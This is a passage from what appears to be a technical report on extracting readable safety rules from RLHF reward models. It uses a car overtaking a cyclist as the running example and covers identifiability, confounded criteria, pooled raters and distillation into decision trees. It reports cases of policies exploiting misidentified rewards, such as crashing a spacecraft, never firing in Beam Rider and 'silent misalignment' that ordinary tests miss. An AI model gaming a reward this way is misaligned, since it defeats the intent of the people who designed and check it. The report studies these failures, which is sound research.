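$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-((r(A)+c) - (r(B)+c))}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Because raters compare paths within one scene, the constant can also differ between scenes. An engineer could add 5 to the score of every path on a dry road and subtract 5 from every path on a wet one without changing any predictions. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. A pass mark such as "reject any path that scores below 1" would therefore mean different things in different scenes. Comparisons also can't establish limits. If raters always pick the wider of two overtakes, their choices show that wider is better, but not that 1.5 metres is enough.

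The constant does no harm in a component that ranks paths within a scene, because the best path stays the best. It can do harm when the developer trains a policy on the scores. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid task in which each step loses the agent 1 point until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length, but each step now earns a point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Similarly, if a simulated overtake ends once the car has passed the cyclist, the car could learn to stay behind her.

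Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every situation $s$ and pays the car for changes in it:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. Suppose the potential is 2 points for every metre the car is out from the centre of its lane, and $\gamma$ is 1, so there is no discounting. The car gains 3 points when it moves out by 1.5 metres and loses them when it moves back. The extra points add up to zero over a complete overtake, so the predicted choices between complete overtakes don't change, and neither does the best way to drive. But an engineer who read the new formula moment by moment would find a reward for moving towards oncoming traffic and a penalty for returning to the lane, neither of which any rater had in mind.

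Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. If raters compare whole drives and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting point. Rewards for situations the car can't reach remain unconstrained. Comparing every possible fragment of a drive would also remove the ambiguity from shaping, but raters would have to compare, for instance, a single moment of driving with an empty clip.

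Perfectly consistent raters are less informative than inconsistent ones. If three in four raters prefer overtake A, we can infer a score difference of about 1.1, but if they all prefer A, the difference could be any positive number. Inconsistent raters are more informative only if their errors follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly for real people.

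### Two rules that fit every record

Shaping doesn't change the best way to drive, but confounded criteria may. In the first pair of clips, overtake A was both wider and slower than overtake B. Suppose that the wider overtake is also the slower one in every pair in the database.

| First overtake | Second overtake | In the data? | Choice under "keep 1.5 metres" | Choice under "pass slowly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
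| 1.8 m at 40 km/h | 1.1 m at 50 km/h | Yes | First | First |
| 2.2 m at 35 km/h | 0.8 m at 55 km/h | Yes | First | First |
| 1.9 m at 70 km/h | 1.2 m at 30 km/h | No | First | Second |

A million more records like the first two would not separate the rules, because the rules can give exactly the same probabilities. A reward of 1 point per metre of gap and a reward of 0.07 points for each km/h of lower speed give the same score differences in both recorded pairs (0.7 and 1.4). So does any mixture of the two whose weights add up to one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general result that comparisons can identify only the parameter directions that affect differences in reward. Overtake A also waited for the oncoming car, so "never pull out while a car is approaching" may fit the data as well.

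Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, created this situation deliberately with a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. On new pairs with the same colouring, the reward model scored the correct clip higher 98% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than chance. A version that worked from camera images got only 17% right, which means it usually favoured the red cube. The size of the drop varied by task, and in the version without images, accuracy barely fell for pushing the larger cube. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task only marginally improved the methods that ignored reasons or used them naively.

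An assessor who tested that first model on held-out data from the same source would have seen the 98% and no sign of a problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that training a policy to optimise a misidentified reward drives it away from the training data, towards behaviour that scores high on the learned reward but low on the true one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which this optimisation makes the outputs less acceptable to people, even though the reward predicted their choices well in training.

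### Judging what happened or what was decided

Extraction also depends on an assumption about how people choose, usually that raters add up the rewards within a clip and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead, and illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape.

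Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 100. The first clip contains no cost yet, so it has the higher sum, 0 against −1. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Regret captures this preference by measuring how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving. Where actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

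where $V^*$ is the most reward that the car can still collect from a given situation. The first clip starts at 0 and ends at −100, a regret of 100. The second starts at −1, because a scrape was the best available outcome, and has a regret of 0.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. Regret predicted the answers better, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The gap is modest, and the task was a game whose rewards the participants had learned beforehand, so neither model can safely be assumed to describe how people judge real traffic. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited choices based on regret determine a reward function whose best policies are correct, while unlimited choices based on summed reward sometimes don't.

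The two assumptions can lead to different written rules. For example, raters might reject a clip that ends with the car in the oncoming lane and a lorry five seconds away. An engineer who assumes summed reward looks for something bad within the clip and may write "do not enter the oncoming lane". An engineer who assumes regret may write "do not start an overtake that cannot be completed". On an empty road, the first rule forbids an overtake that the second allows.

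*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge by regret but the developer fits a model that assumes they judge by summed reward, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. If it learns this exactly, a policy trained on its scores still has the correct best behaviour, though learning errors can change that. Even then, an engineer who reads the scores could be misled. Scraping the wall scores 0 when it is the best way to avoid a crash, the same as faultless driving, so the engineer could conclude that the raters don't mind scrapes.

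Raters' choices also depend on habit and limited attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the log-odds of a choice as attention times the difference in value, plus a default leaning. If 75% of raters choose overtake A over overtake B, the log-odds are 1.1. That fits raters who value A more by 1.1 points, with full attention and no default leaning. It also fits raters who value B more by 1 point, with half attention and a default leaning of 1.6 towards A because its clip looks calmer (0.5 × (−1) + 1.6 = 1.1). A bigger network or more choices can't separate these explanations. Assuming no default leaning settles which option the raters value more, but not by how much.

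Developers have some control over which criterion people use to judge behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to judge by either summed reward or regret, and their choices then fitted the taught model better. When participants had to apply the training to a different game, it carried over for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because the harder calculation tired them. Changing only the wording of the question also affected choices in some settings. The evidence for any extracted rule should therefore include how the raters were trained and the exact question they were asked.

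### A rule that no rater holds

The difficulties described so far would arise even with a single rater. Real databases pool choices from many raters, and the reward model usually has no input identifying who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others.

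Suppose half the raters care only about the gap and half only about low speed, and they compare every pair among four overtakes:

| Overtake | Gap | Speed | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.8 m | 70 km/h | 50% |
| Q | 1.5 m | 45 km/h | 67% |
| R | 0.9 m | 30 km/h | 50% |
| S | 1.4 m | 50 km/h | 33% |

The reward model ranks Q first, although half the raters like P best and the other half like R best. An engineer might extract a rule for trading gap against speed that no rater holds. The ranking also depends on which clips the developer included. Without S, which both groups consider worse than Q, the other three overtakes tie, each preferred in 50% of its comparisons.

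Pooling also discards how strongly each rater feels. If 80 raters find a narrow pass slightly more convenient and 20 who cycle to work consider it life-threatening, the database records 80 votes to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use such comparisons to rank options correctly by their average value to the raters.

They demonstrated the effect of pooling on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time, which matches neither set of instructions.

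The exact Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can fit any scores. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real training has sparse data and has to generalise across prompts, which obscures the voting rule at work. The basic problem also arises outside pairwise votes. *PEBS* (2026) describes raters who use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways, so that pooling their scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

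Developers can at least detect when preference data pool different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the visible features explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. An assessor could ask for the same calculation on driving data, or ask the developer to keep the raters' identities and instructions with every record.

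### Is an equivalent rule good enough?

A developer could reply that certification needs only rules that lead to the same driving throughout the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work), not the raters' one true reward. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. By this test, most of the data sources they studied are good enough for computing a best policy if the environment stays the same. Perfectly consistent comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the options.

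The reply works for potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. It can also work for "keep 1.5 metres" and "pass slowly". If the module that proposes paths offers only slow, wide overtakes and fast, narrow ones, the two rules always favour the same options, so either one correctly describes the car's choices. The developer should record in the safety case that the module offers only these two kinds of overtake, because an update could change that.

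The reasons for a safety requirement come from the hazard analysis, so no one needs to know the raters' private motives. But the developer needs evidence from the whole operational design domain, and preference data may cover only part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that both Bradley-Terry and DPO identify differences in reward only where the comparisons provide coverage. If the design domain includes roads where cars pass cyclists at 70 km/h and no rater judged such a pass, the two rules' agreement on slower roads is not evidence that they are equivalent at that speed.

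The reply can also fail when road conditions change. Suppose a certain way of pulling back in leaves a safe gap 90% of the time in the simulator and a dangerously short one 10% of the time. One reward function gives 1 point for the safe gap and deducts 9 for the short one, while another gives 0 for both. The expected reward is 0 either way, so both lead to the same driving. On a wet road where half the attempts leave a dangerously short gap, the expected reward is −4 under the first function and still 0 under the second.

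Neither demonstrations in the simulator nor comparisons by raters who judge decisions by regret can distinguish these functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that with such data, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. The proof requires the reward to depend on an action's outcome, as it does here. Raters who judge what happened can distinguish the two functions if they see both outcomes. But if ice never occurs in the simulator, their choices don't limit the rewards for driving on it.

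### Data that narrows the choice

The easiest remedy for the confounded rules is to show raters the missing pair, the wide overtake at 70 km/h and the narrow one at 30 km/h. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, automated this kind of selection for robot arms. Their method uses a person's demonstrations to estimate which features the person taught well and which they neglected, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a bystander. It discards the unreliable estimates and selects comparisons likely to settle them. In simulation it scored 13% higher than standard question selection after five questions, and 11% higher after ten.

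In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about improved the results further. The drawback for driving is that people who attend to a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others, and one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give it. In simulations with one neglected feature, the method with explanations peaked early and then got worse. People rating overtakes should therefore also see pairs in which gap and speed conflict, without being told to consider only one of them.

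Merker and colleagues used simulated clips because a real robot can't safely carry out arbitrary movements. A safety filter would have removed the bad examples, and the team cites research showing that reward models trained on such filtered data overrate behaviour that people reject. Preference data recorded only from a well-behaved test car would have the same weakness.

Stated reasons also help. Hwang and colleagues attached the explanation "the cube is larger" to the simulated choices and trained the model to base its preference on the part of its representation that matched the reason. With two tasks in training, the model was 82% accurate on the picking task after the colour swap, compared with 60% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy was 78%. A looser version of the method reached only 63%. The explanations were also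 always correct, which real raters' explanations won't be.

Judgements of "no difference" are also useful. If raters are indifferent between two overtakes with equal gaps but different speeds, speed probably matters little to them within that range. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties for training by how much they reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features.

Demonstrations can supply situations that the clips lack, but they don't remove the shaping problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. For the cyclist component, that would mean collecting data on overtakes on dry, wet and icy roads.

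Safety requirements need limits, so the most useful addition to comparisons between options may be an absolute question, such as "Is this overtake acceptable?" *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a model where each option has an average score and a spread, judgements against two fixed thresholds determine both. Comparisons alone cannot determine both. The answers would show where raters set the limit, but the hazard analysts would still have to decide whether that limit is safe.

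All these methods work best when someone already suspects which criteria are confounded. Merker and colleagues start from a given list of candidate features, and raters can explain only the clips they are shown. The hazard analysis would flag the blind bend, so it is the obvious source for both the list and the clips.

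## Can a reward model be reduced to a readable decision tree?

Developers can reduce a reward model to a readable decision tree if its inputs are a manageable number of measured quantities, such as distances and speeds. They usually lose some accuracy, and recovering it makes the tree larger and harder to read. If the inputs are camera images or text, a neural network normally has to convert them into features the tree can test, and that network remains unreadable.

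A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. For an overtaking path, the first test might be whether the gap to the cyclist is under 1.2 metres, and the result determines which test comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which holds a score. Each route from the first test to a leaf is a list of conditions, so an engineer can write it as a sentence.

### Copying a network or doing without one

A developer can get such a tree by distillation, which means training a simpler, readable model to reproduce the outputs of a complex one. The developer keeps the neural reward model and uses it to label training examples for the tree. Fidelity is how often the tree's output matches the network's. For a reward model, a sensible test is to give both models pairs of paths for the same scene and count how often they rank the same path higher.

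The other way is to fit the tree directly to the raters' choices, without training a neural reward model. The tree then has no network to match, so the relevant measures are how often it predicts human choices on unseen pairs (its reconstruction accuracy) and how a policy trained on its scores behaves.

Language model researchers also use the term "reward model distillation" for a different technique, which trains a policy to match a reward model's scores. This produces another neural network, which an assessor could not read.

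### Extracting a tree by asking questions

Rule extraction from neural networks is older than RLHF. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced the TREPAN algorithm in the mid-1990s. TREPAN only sends inputs to a network and records the outputs, so it needs no access to the network's weights.

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of examples, because a few hundred records at the top of the tree leave only a handful for the tests near the bottom. TREPAN makes up new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a given point and has the network label them, so at least 1,000 cases inform every split. It grows the tree next at the point with the largest value of

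$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. If 30% of inputs arrive at a point and the tree and the network agree on 80% of them, the value is 0.06.

On four data sets, TREPAN's trees had about 9 to 12 tests on average and agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of unseen cases. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree needed 10 tests, while a standard algorithm trained directly on the data needed 155 and was slightly less accurate. On another DNA task, the tree gave the correct answer more often (87.6% of cases) than it gave the answer of the network it was supposed to describe (85.7%). *NN2Rules* (2022) measures fidelity separately on cases that the network gets wrong, since people often use explanations to understand a model's errors. In the cyclist component, these cases would be the pairs where the reward model contradicts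 the raters.

Querying the network is particularly useful when criteria such as gap and speed are confounded. No rater judged a wide overtake at 70 km/h, but the trained network still gives it a score, and TREPAN would query that score because it draws each feature's value separately. The resulting tree shows which mixture of the two criteria the network learned, but not which one the raters meant. Drawing values separately also produces some physically impossible scenes, and the tree may use some of its tests on them.

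Later work added better measurements. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) found that extracted trees of 31 nodes (tests and leaves together) matched the original model substantially better than rule lists and decision sets, two other readable formats. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) estimates how many queries and tests a tree needs for a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that the tree very probably disagrees with the model on no more than a chosen share of inputs. The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the queries, so one obtained on dry roads doesn't extend to ice.

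### What a proof about a tree covers

Trees also suit automatic verification. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER for this purpose, though it distils a policy rather than a reward model. VIPER first runs the trained network and fits a tree to the actions the network chose. It then runs the tree, whose mistakes lead to situations the network never reached. VIPER checks what the network would have done in those situations, adds these cases to the data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to situations where the worst action would lose the most reward, which keeps the tree accurate where errors matter most.

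Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of the video game Pong perfectly in testing. They gave the tree and the physics of the game to Z3, an automatic logic solver. Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, and Z3 proved that the revised tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

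The original network did not lose from that starting position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other faults. The proof covers only the tree. A developer who wants to rely on such a proof has to put the tree itself in the car, because a network can have faults that are absent from a tree that documents it.

### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

VIPER's trees describe what a system does in each situation, but not which outcomes earn it a high score. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, built the reward model itself as a tree, directly from human comparisons. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

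1. A rater watches two clips and indicates which is better and by how much.
2. The algorithm gives every clip a single number, chosen so that the differences between clips fit the ratings as closely as possible.
3. It spreads each clip's number evenly over the clip's moments. A leaf's reward is the average over all the moments that fall in that leaf.
4. It tries every feature and every threshold in the data, and makes the split that leaves the moments in each leaf most alike. It continues until the tree reaches a size limit.
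5. It merges leaves again, one pair at a time, and keeps the size with the best balance between prediction errors and number of leaves.
6. It selects new pairs for rating, with a bias towards clips that seem good or whose value is uncertain.

Suppose one leaf covers all moments with a gap under 1.2 metres. A well-liked overtake lasts ten moments and scores 10 points, so each moment gets 1 point. A disliked overtake of the same length scores −10, so each moment gets −1. If the well-liked overtake has one moment in the leaf and the disliked one has four, the leaf's reward is the average over those five moments, $(1 \times 1 + 4 \times (-1))/5 = -0.6$.

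Spreading the credit evenly is simple but risky, because anything that often happens in good clips earns a reward, whether or not it made them good. The risk showed in a test where 62 people supplied preferences for four simulated tasks, with about 600 comparisons per task. The policies trained on the trees did nearly as well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum as those trained on error-free computer-generated preferences, but they failed at a maze and at driving a small car to a goal.

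The car's reward tree had eight leaves, and reading it was enough to find the fault. The top two tests sensibly gave the most reward for reaching the goal and a little for being near it. Further away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of its starting position and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful clips showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on the right, and the tree learned this coincidence as a general rule. Some of the trained cars drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind them.

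In another test, a single participant rated spacecraft landings while the policy was still learning. In the first run the ratings stopped early, and the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the policy learned to crash the craft. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of ratings over more of the training, the tree rewarded slow descent and penalised anything faster than a threshold of 0.55 in the simulator's units. This speed limit is close to the form of a requirement, although nobody had derived it from a hazard.

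### Fast jets

The most thorough comparison with neural reward models comes from aviation. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) set three tasks for a simulated fast jet: turning onto another aircraft's path and following it, chasing an aircraft that moved erratically, and approaching a runway.

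The researchers wrote a scoring function for each task and used it, instead of pilots, to choose the better of two flights 1,000 times per run. This makes the result less realistic but much easier to check, because the correct rule is known. They also changed how the tree grows so that each new split reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices as much as possible.

The table compares reward models by how much worse a policy trained on each one flew than a policy trained on the true scoring function. A score of 0 means the two policies flew equally well, 1 means the reward model's policy was as bad as random flying, and a negative number means it flew better than the policy trained on the true function. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

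| Task | Neural reward model | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Trees with roughly 20 leaves each performed 4 to 12 percentage points worse than the networks, on a scale from random performance to performance with the true reward. On two of the tasks, the trees predicted the direction of the preferences better than the networks did but produced worse policies, so high reconstruction accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour.

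The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves and recovered only part of the true scoring function. The function deducts 100 points below an altitude of 50, and the tree contained exactly that threshold. Policies trained on the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The function also sets the ideal distance from the other aircraft at 20, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it doesn't distinguish a distance of 20 from one of 2. An engineer reading the tree would have learned that closer is better but not how close is too close, which is the most important thing to know for a car following a cyclist.

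The tree's scores can also be traced to particular comparisons, which a network doesn't allow. To explain why flying below 50 scores so badly, Bewley and colleagues looked up the 49 comparisons between flights that had entered that leaf and flights that had entered the neighbouring one. In every comparison, the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf was preferred. They also traced a suspiciously high score to a leaf that contained a single moment of one flight. ISO 26262 calls for tracing to a hazard rather than to a preference, but a safety analyst could use such a list of comparisons to decide which leaves rest on too little evidence.

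Performance held up until about 20% of the choices were wrong, which is encouraging for learning from human data. The choice of features is a bigger question. The researchers consulted aerospace engineers to define 30 quantities that the tree could test, and these included everything in the scoring functions. If real pilots judge by something that isn't on the list, the tree could only use listed quantities that correlate with it.

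### Trees that train like networks

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tried to learn a tree without the list of features. Growing a tree split by split doesn't work well on raw images, where a single pixel means little. Their differentiable decision trees instead adjust all the tests at once, using gradual corrections to reduce the Bradley-Terry error, as a neural reward model does.

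Gradual correction requires soft routing. Instead of sending an input either left or right, each test computes a probability of going left,

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w} + b)}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ are learned, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the test is. The score is the average of all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. If an overtake has a 60% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, its score is 0.6. To make the score readable afterwards, hard routing takes only the most probable leaf, so the same overtake scores 1. Even then, a test is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which is harder to put into a sentence than "the gap is under 1.2 metres".

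CartPole is a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright without running off its track. Policies trained on a tree with three tests scored the maximum of 200 points under hard routing, matching those trained on the true reward, while a neural reward model led to a score of 156. But the tree's tests depended almost entirely on the pole's angle and hardly at all on the cart's position. In the training clips, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so position seldom mattered. When the cart started near the end of the track, policies trained on the tree scored about 8 points and those trained on the neural reward model about 21, compared with 172 for those trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because ordinary performance tests don't reveal it. They had expected the bias in this case, which made it easier to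 spot.

In a grid of handwritten digits, where each digit was worth its own value, policies trained on the trees came close to those trained on a neural reward model:

| Digits | Neural reward model | Tree, soft routing | Tree, hard routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| 0 to 9 | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |

The percentages compare each policy with the best possible one. The readable version does worst in both rows, and the tree for ten digits was already hard to interpret with four levels of tests.

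The researchers also extended the method to two Atari games. To interpret a test that the tree applied to video frames, they sorted the frames by how likely the test was to send them down the left branch and looked at both ends of the list. In Breakout, where the player earns points by hitting bricks, the tree rewarded frames with missing bricks. In Beam Rider, it gave a low score to a yellow flash, which appears when the player destroys an enemy but also when the player loses a life. Policies trained on the tree learned to hide at the edge of the screen and never fire. A neural reward model produced the same behaviour, but only the tree allowed the researchers to detect the problem before training a policy. The tree was clearly worse than the neural network as a source of rewards. With the best and worst quarters of the runs excluded, policies trained on the best readable version averaged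 17 points in Breakout and 64 in Beam Rider, against 49 and 255 for those trained on the network.

Kalra and Brown suggest, as future work, distilling existing neural reward models into such trees. Studies published since then have mostly distilled policies, so it is still unclear how closely a readable tree could match a neural reward model of driving.

### Readable on top of a network

The readable reward models with the highest scores are those for language models, and they also show most clearly which parts of such a model remain unreadable. In January 2025, Min Li published a reward model for chatbot answers that ends in a decision tree. A network with 27 billion parameters rates each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A tree with three levels of tests then compares the ratings of two answers and outputs the probability that a person would prefer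 the first.

The readable version scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better answer, while the network it was built on scored 94.3. Because their scores differ, the readable version is a new reward model and not a description of the old one. No one measured how often the two agree.

A path through this tree reads roughly like "the first answer is more helpful by at least 0.03". The tree leaves the difficult part unexplained, because "helpful" stands for a calculation in the network. The sentence isn't verifiable as a safety requirement, because a tester has no independent way to measure a helpfulness difference of 0.03.

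The trees are more useful for comparing judges. Using people's ratings as inputs, Li fitted one tree to human choices and one to the choices of each language model tested. The trees for people and GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness, while the tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity. A developer who lets a language model choose between driving paths could make the same comparison with gap, speed and delay as the inputs.

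Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid fixed ratings in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. Their model, SARM, contains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The larger version has about 65,000 features, with at most 192 active for any answer. SARM is not a decision tree, but its reward is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight, so every score can be broken down into contributions from individual features.

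SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3. This score can't be compared with the 95.4 above, because RewardBench 2 is much harder than the test used there. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scores 93.1 on the easier test and 71.8 on RewardBench 2. Developers can also edit SARM. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

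GPT-4o names each feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common. Some of the names fit badly. A feature labelled as derogatory and offensive responds to a mild joke about sausages, and one labelled as ethical considerations responds to "feel free to ask". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the features correspond to human concepts. The language-model layers that produce the features, half of the original network, are as opaque as before.

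In a car, too, a neural network estimates the cyclist's position from camera images before any tree can test the gap. But the gap is a physical quantity, so a test engineer can measure it on a track and find out how far off the estimate is, which nobody can do for helpfulness or feature 13950.

### A tree for the cyclist component

Suppose the developer distils the cyclist component's reward model by querying it on simulated roads, including bends. The tree may test the gap, the passing speed, the time until the nearest detected oncoming vehicle arrives, and the distance that the car can see ahead. An invented result with five leaves could look like this:

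| Route through the tree | Score | As a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle under 6 s away | 0.3 | Overtaking with a detected oncoming vehicle less than 6 seconds away ranks below all other overtakes. |
| None under 6 s, gap under 1.2 m, over 40 km/h | 0.9 | With the road apparently clear, a narrow, fast pass ranks lowest. |
| None under 6 s, gap under 1.2 m, up to 40 km/h | 1.5 | A narrow pass ranks higher if the car is doing 40 km/h or less. |
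| None under 6 s, gap from 1.2 m to under 1.7 m | 2.0 | A pass with at least 1.2 metres ranks above any narrower one, at any speed. |
| None under 6 s, gap of 1.7 m or more | 2.5 | A pass with at least 1.7 metres ranks highest, at any speed and with any view ahead. |

The problem with blind bends appears in the last sentence. The tree could have tested how far ahead the car can see but never did, so a wide pass gets the top score even where a hedge hides the road. A missing test is weaker evidence than a test in the tree, because pruning may have removed it. An analyst should therefore query the network directly on a few hundred bends before recording the finding.

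The sentences rank overtakes but set no limits on them. If the path generator offers only overtakes with an oncoming vehicle less than 6 seconds away, the car still follows the highest-ranked one. The tree can also differ from the reward model in how strongly it prefers one overtake to another. The reward model's scores for overtakes A and B predict that 75% of raters choose A. If the oncoming car in overtake B is 8 seconds away, the tree scores A at 2.5 and B at 0.9, which predicts 83%. Fidelity counts this as full agreement because both rank A above B.

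Two passes with gaps of 1.8 and 2.4 metres end up in the same leaf and tie, although the network probably separates them. More leaves would fix this, and a simplified case shows how many. Suppose the network's score rises steadily with the gap and falls steadily with speed, both criteria matter equally, and overtakes are spread evenly over both ranges. The tree cuts each range into $k$ equal parts, which makes $k^2$ leaves. For two random overtakes, with a tie counted as half right, the fidelity works out as

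$$1 - \frac{7k^2 + 2}{18k^3}$$

If only the gap mattered, a tree with $L$ leaves would reach $1 - 1/(2L)$.

| Leaves | Fidelity if only the gap matters | Fidelity if gap and speed matter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 79% |
| 16 | 97% | 90% |
| 64 | 99% | 95% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 98% |

With two criteria, halving the disagreement takes about four times as many leaves, and with three it would take about eight times as many. Well-placed splits can reduce the number somewhat, but the tree still approximates a smooth trade-off with steps. Some rules need much larger trees, such as a majority vote among many conditions, where the tree grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Sharp limits, such as the altitude threshold in the chase, need few leaves by comparison.

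Measured results also show that better performance takes larger trees. VIPER needed 31 nodes to break even at Pong, 127 to win by 20 points and 769 to win by the maximum of 21. For a simulated running robot, its tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), performance approached that of the original controller as the trees grew towards 31 tests, and did so faster when the algorithm added tests only where they helped. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can't work through a deep VIPER tree, even though a computer can always list the conditions behind an action. Such a tree is still suitable for automatic proofs, but not as a document for a human assessor.

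In the simplified case, the tree and the network disagree only about overtakes with nearly equal scores, which does little harm. Real disagreements may cluster in rare scenes. If 1% of queries involve blind bends and the tree is wrong about all of them, TREPAN's formula gives the point they reach in the tree a priority of 0.01. A point that 30% of queries reach with 90% agreement gets 0.03, so TREPAN splits it first. If the tree's size is limited, it may never include a test for blind bends. The developer can generate more queries for scenes listed in the hazard analysis, much as VIPER gives extra weight to situations where a wrong action has serious consequences. The developer can also report fidelity separately for each hazard.

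An assessor also has to check that the reported fidelity was measured on the printed tree. *ReShap* (2026), a study of distilled game policies, prints its trees cut to three levels for readability but openly reports the fidelity of the full trees. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a safety case needs a figure for the printed tree itself. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shows how to get one by removing tests step by step and measuring performance after each removal. For the cyclist component, a developer could file the whole series of trees and measurements so that the assessor can see how much performance is lost in the final, readable version.

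## Can a language model write the criteria down as principles?

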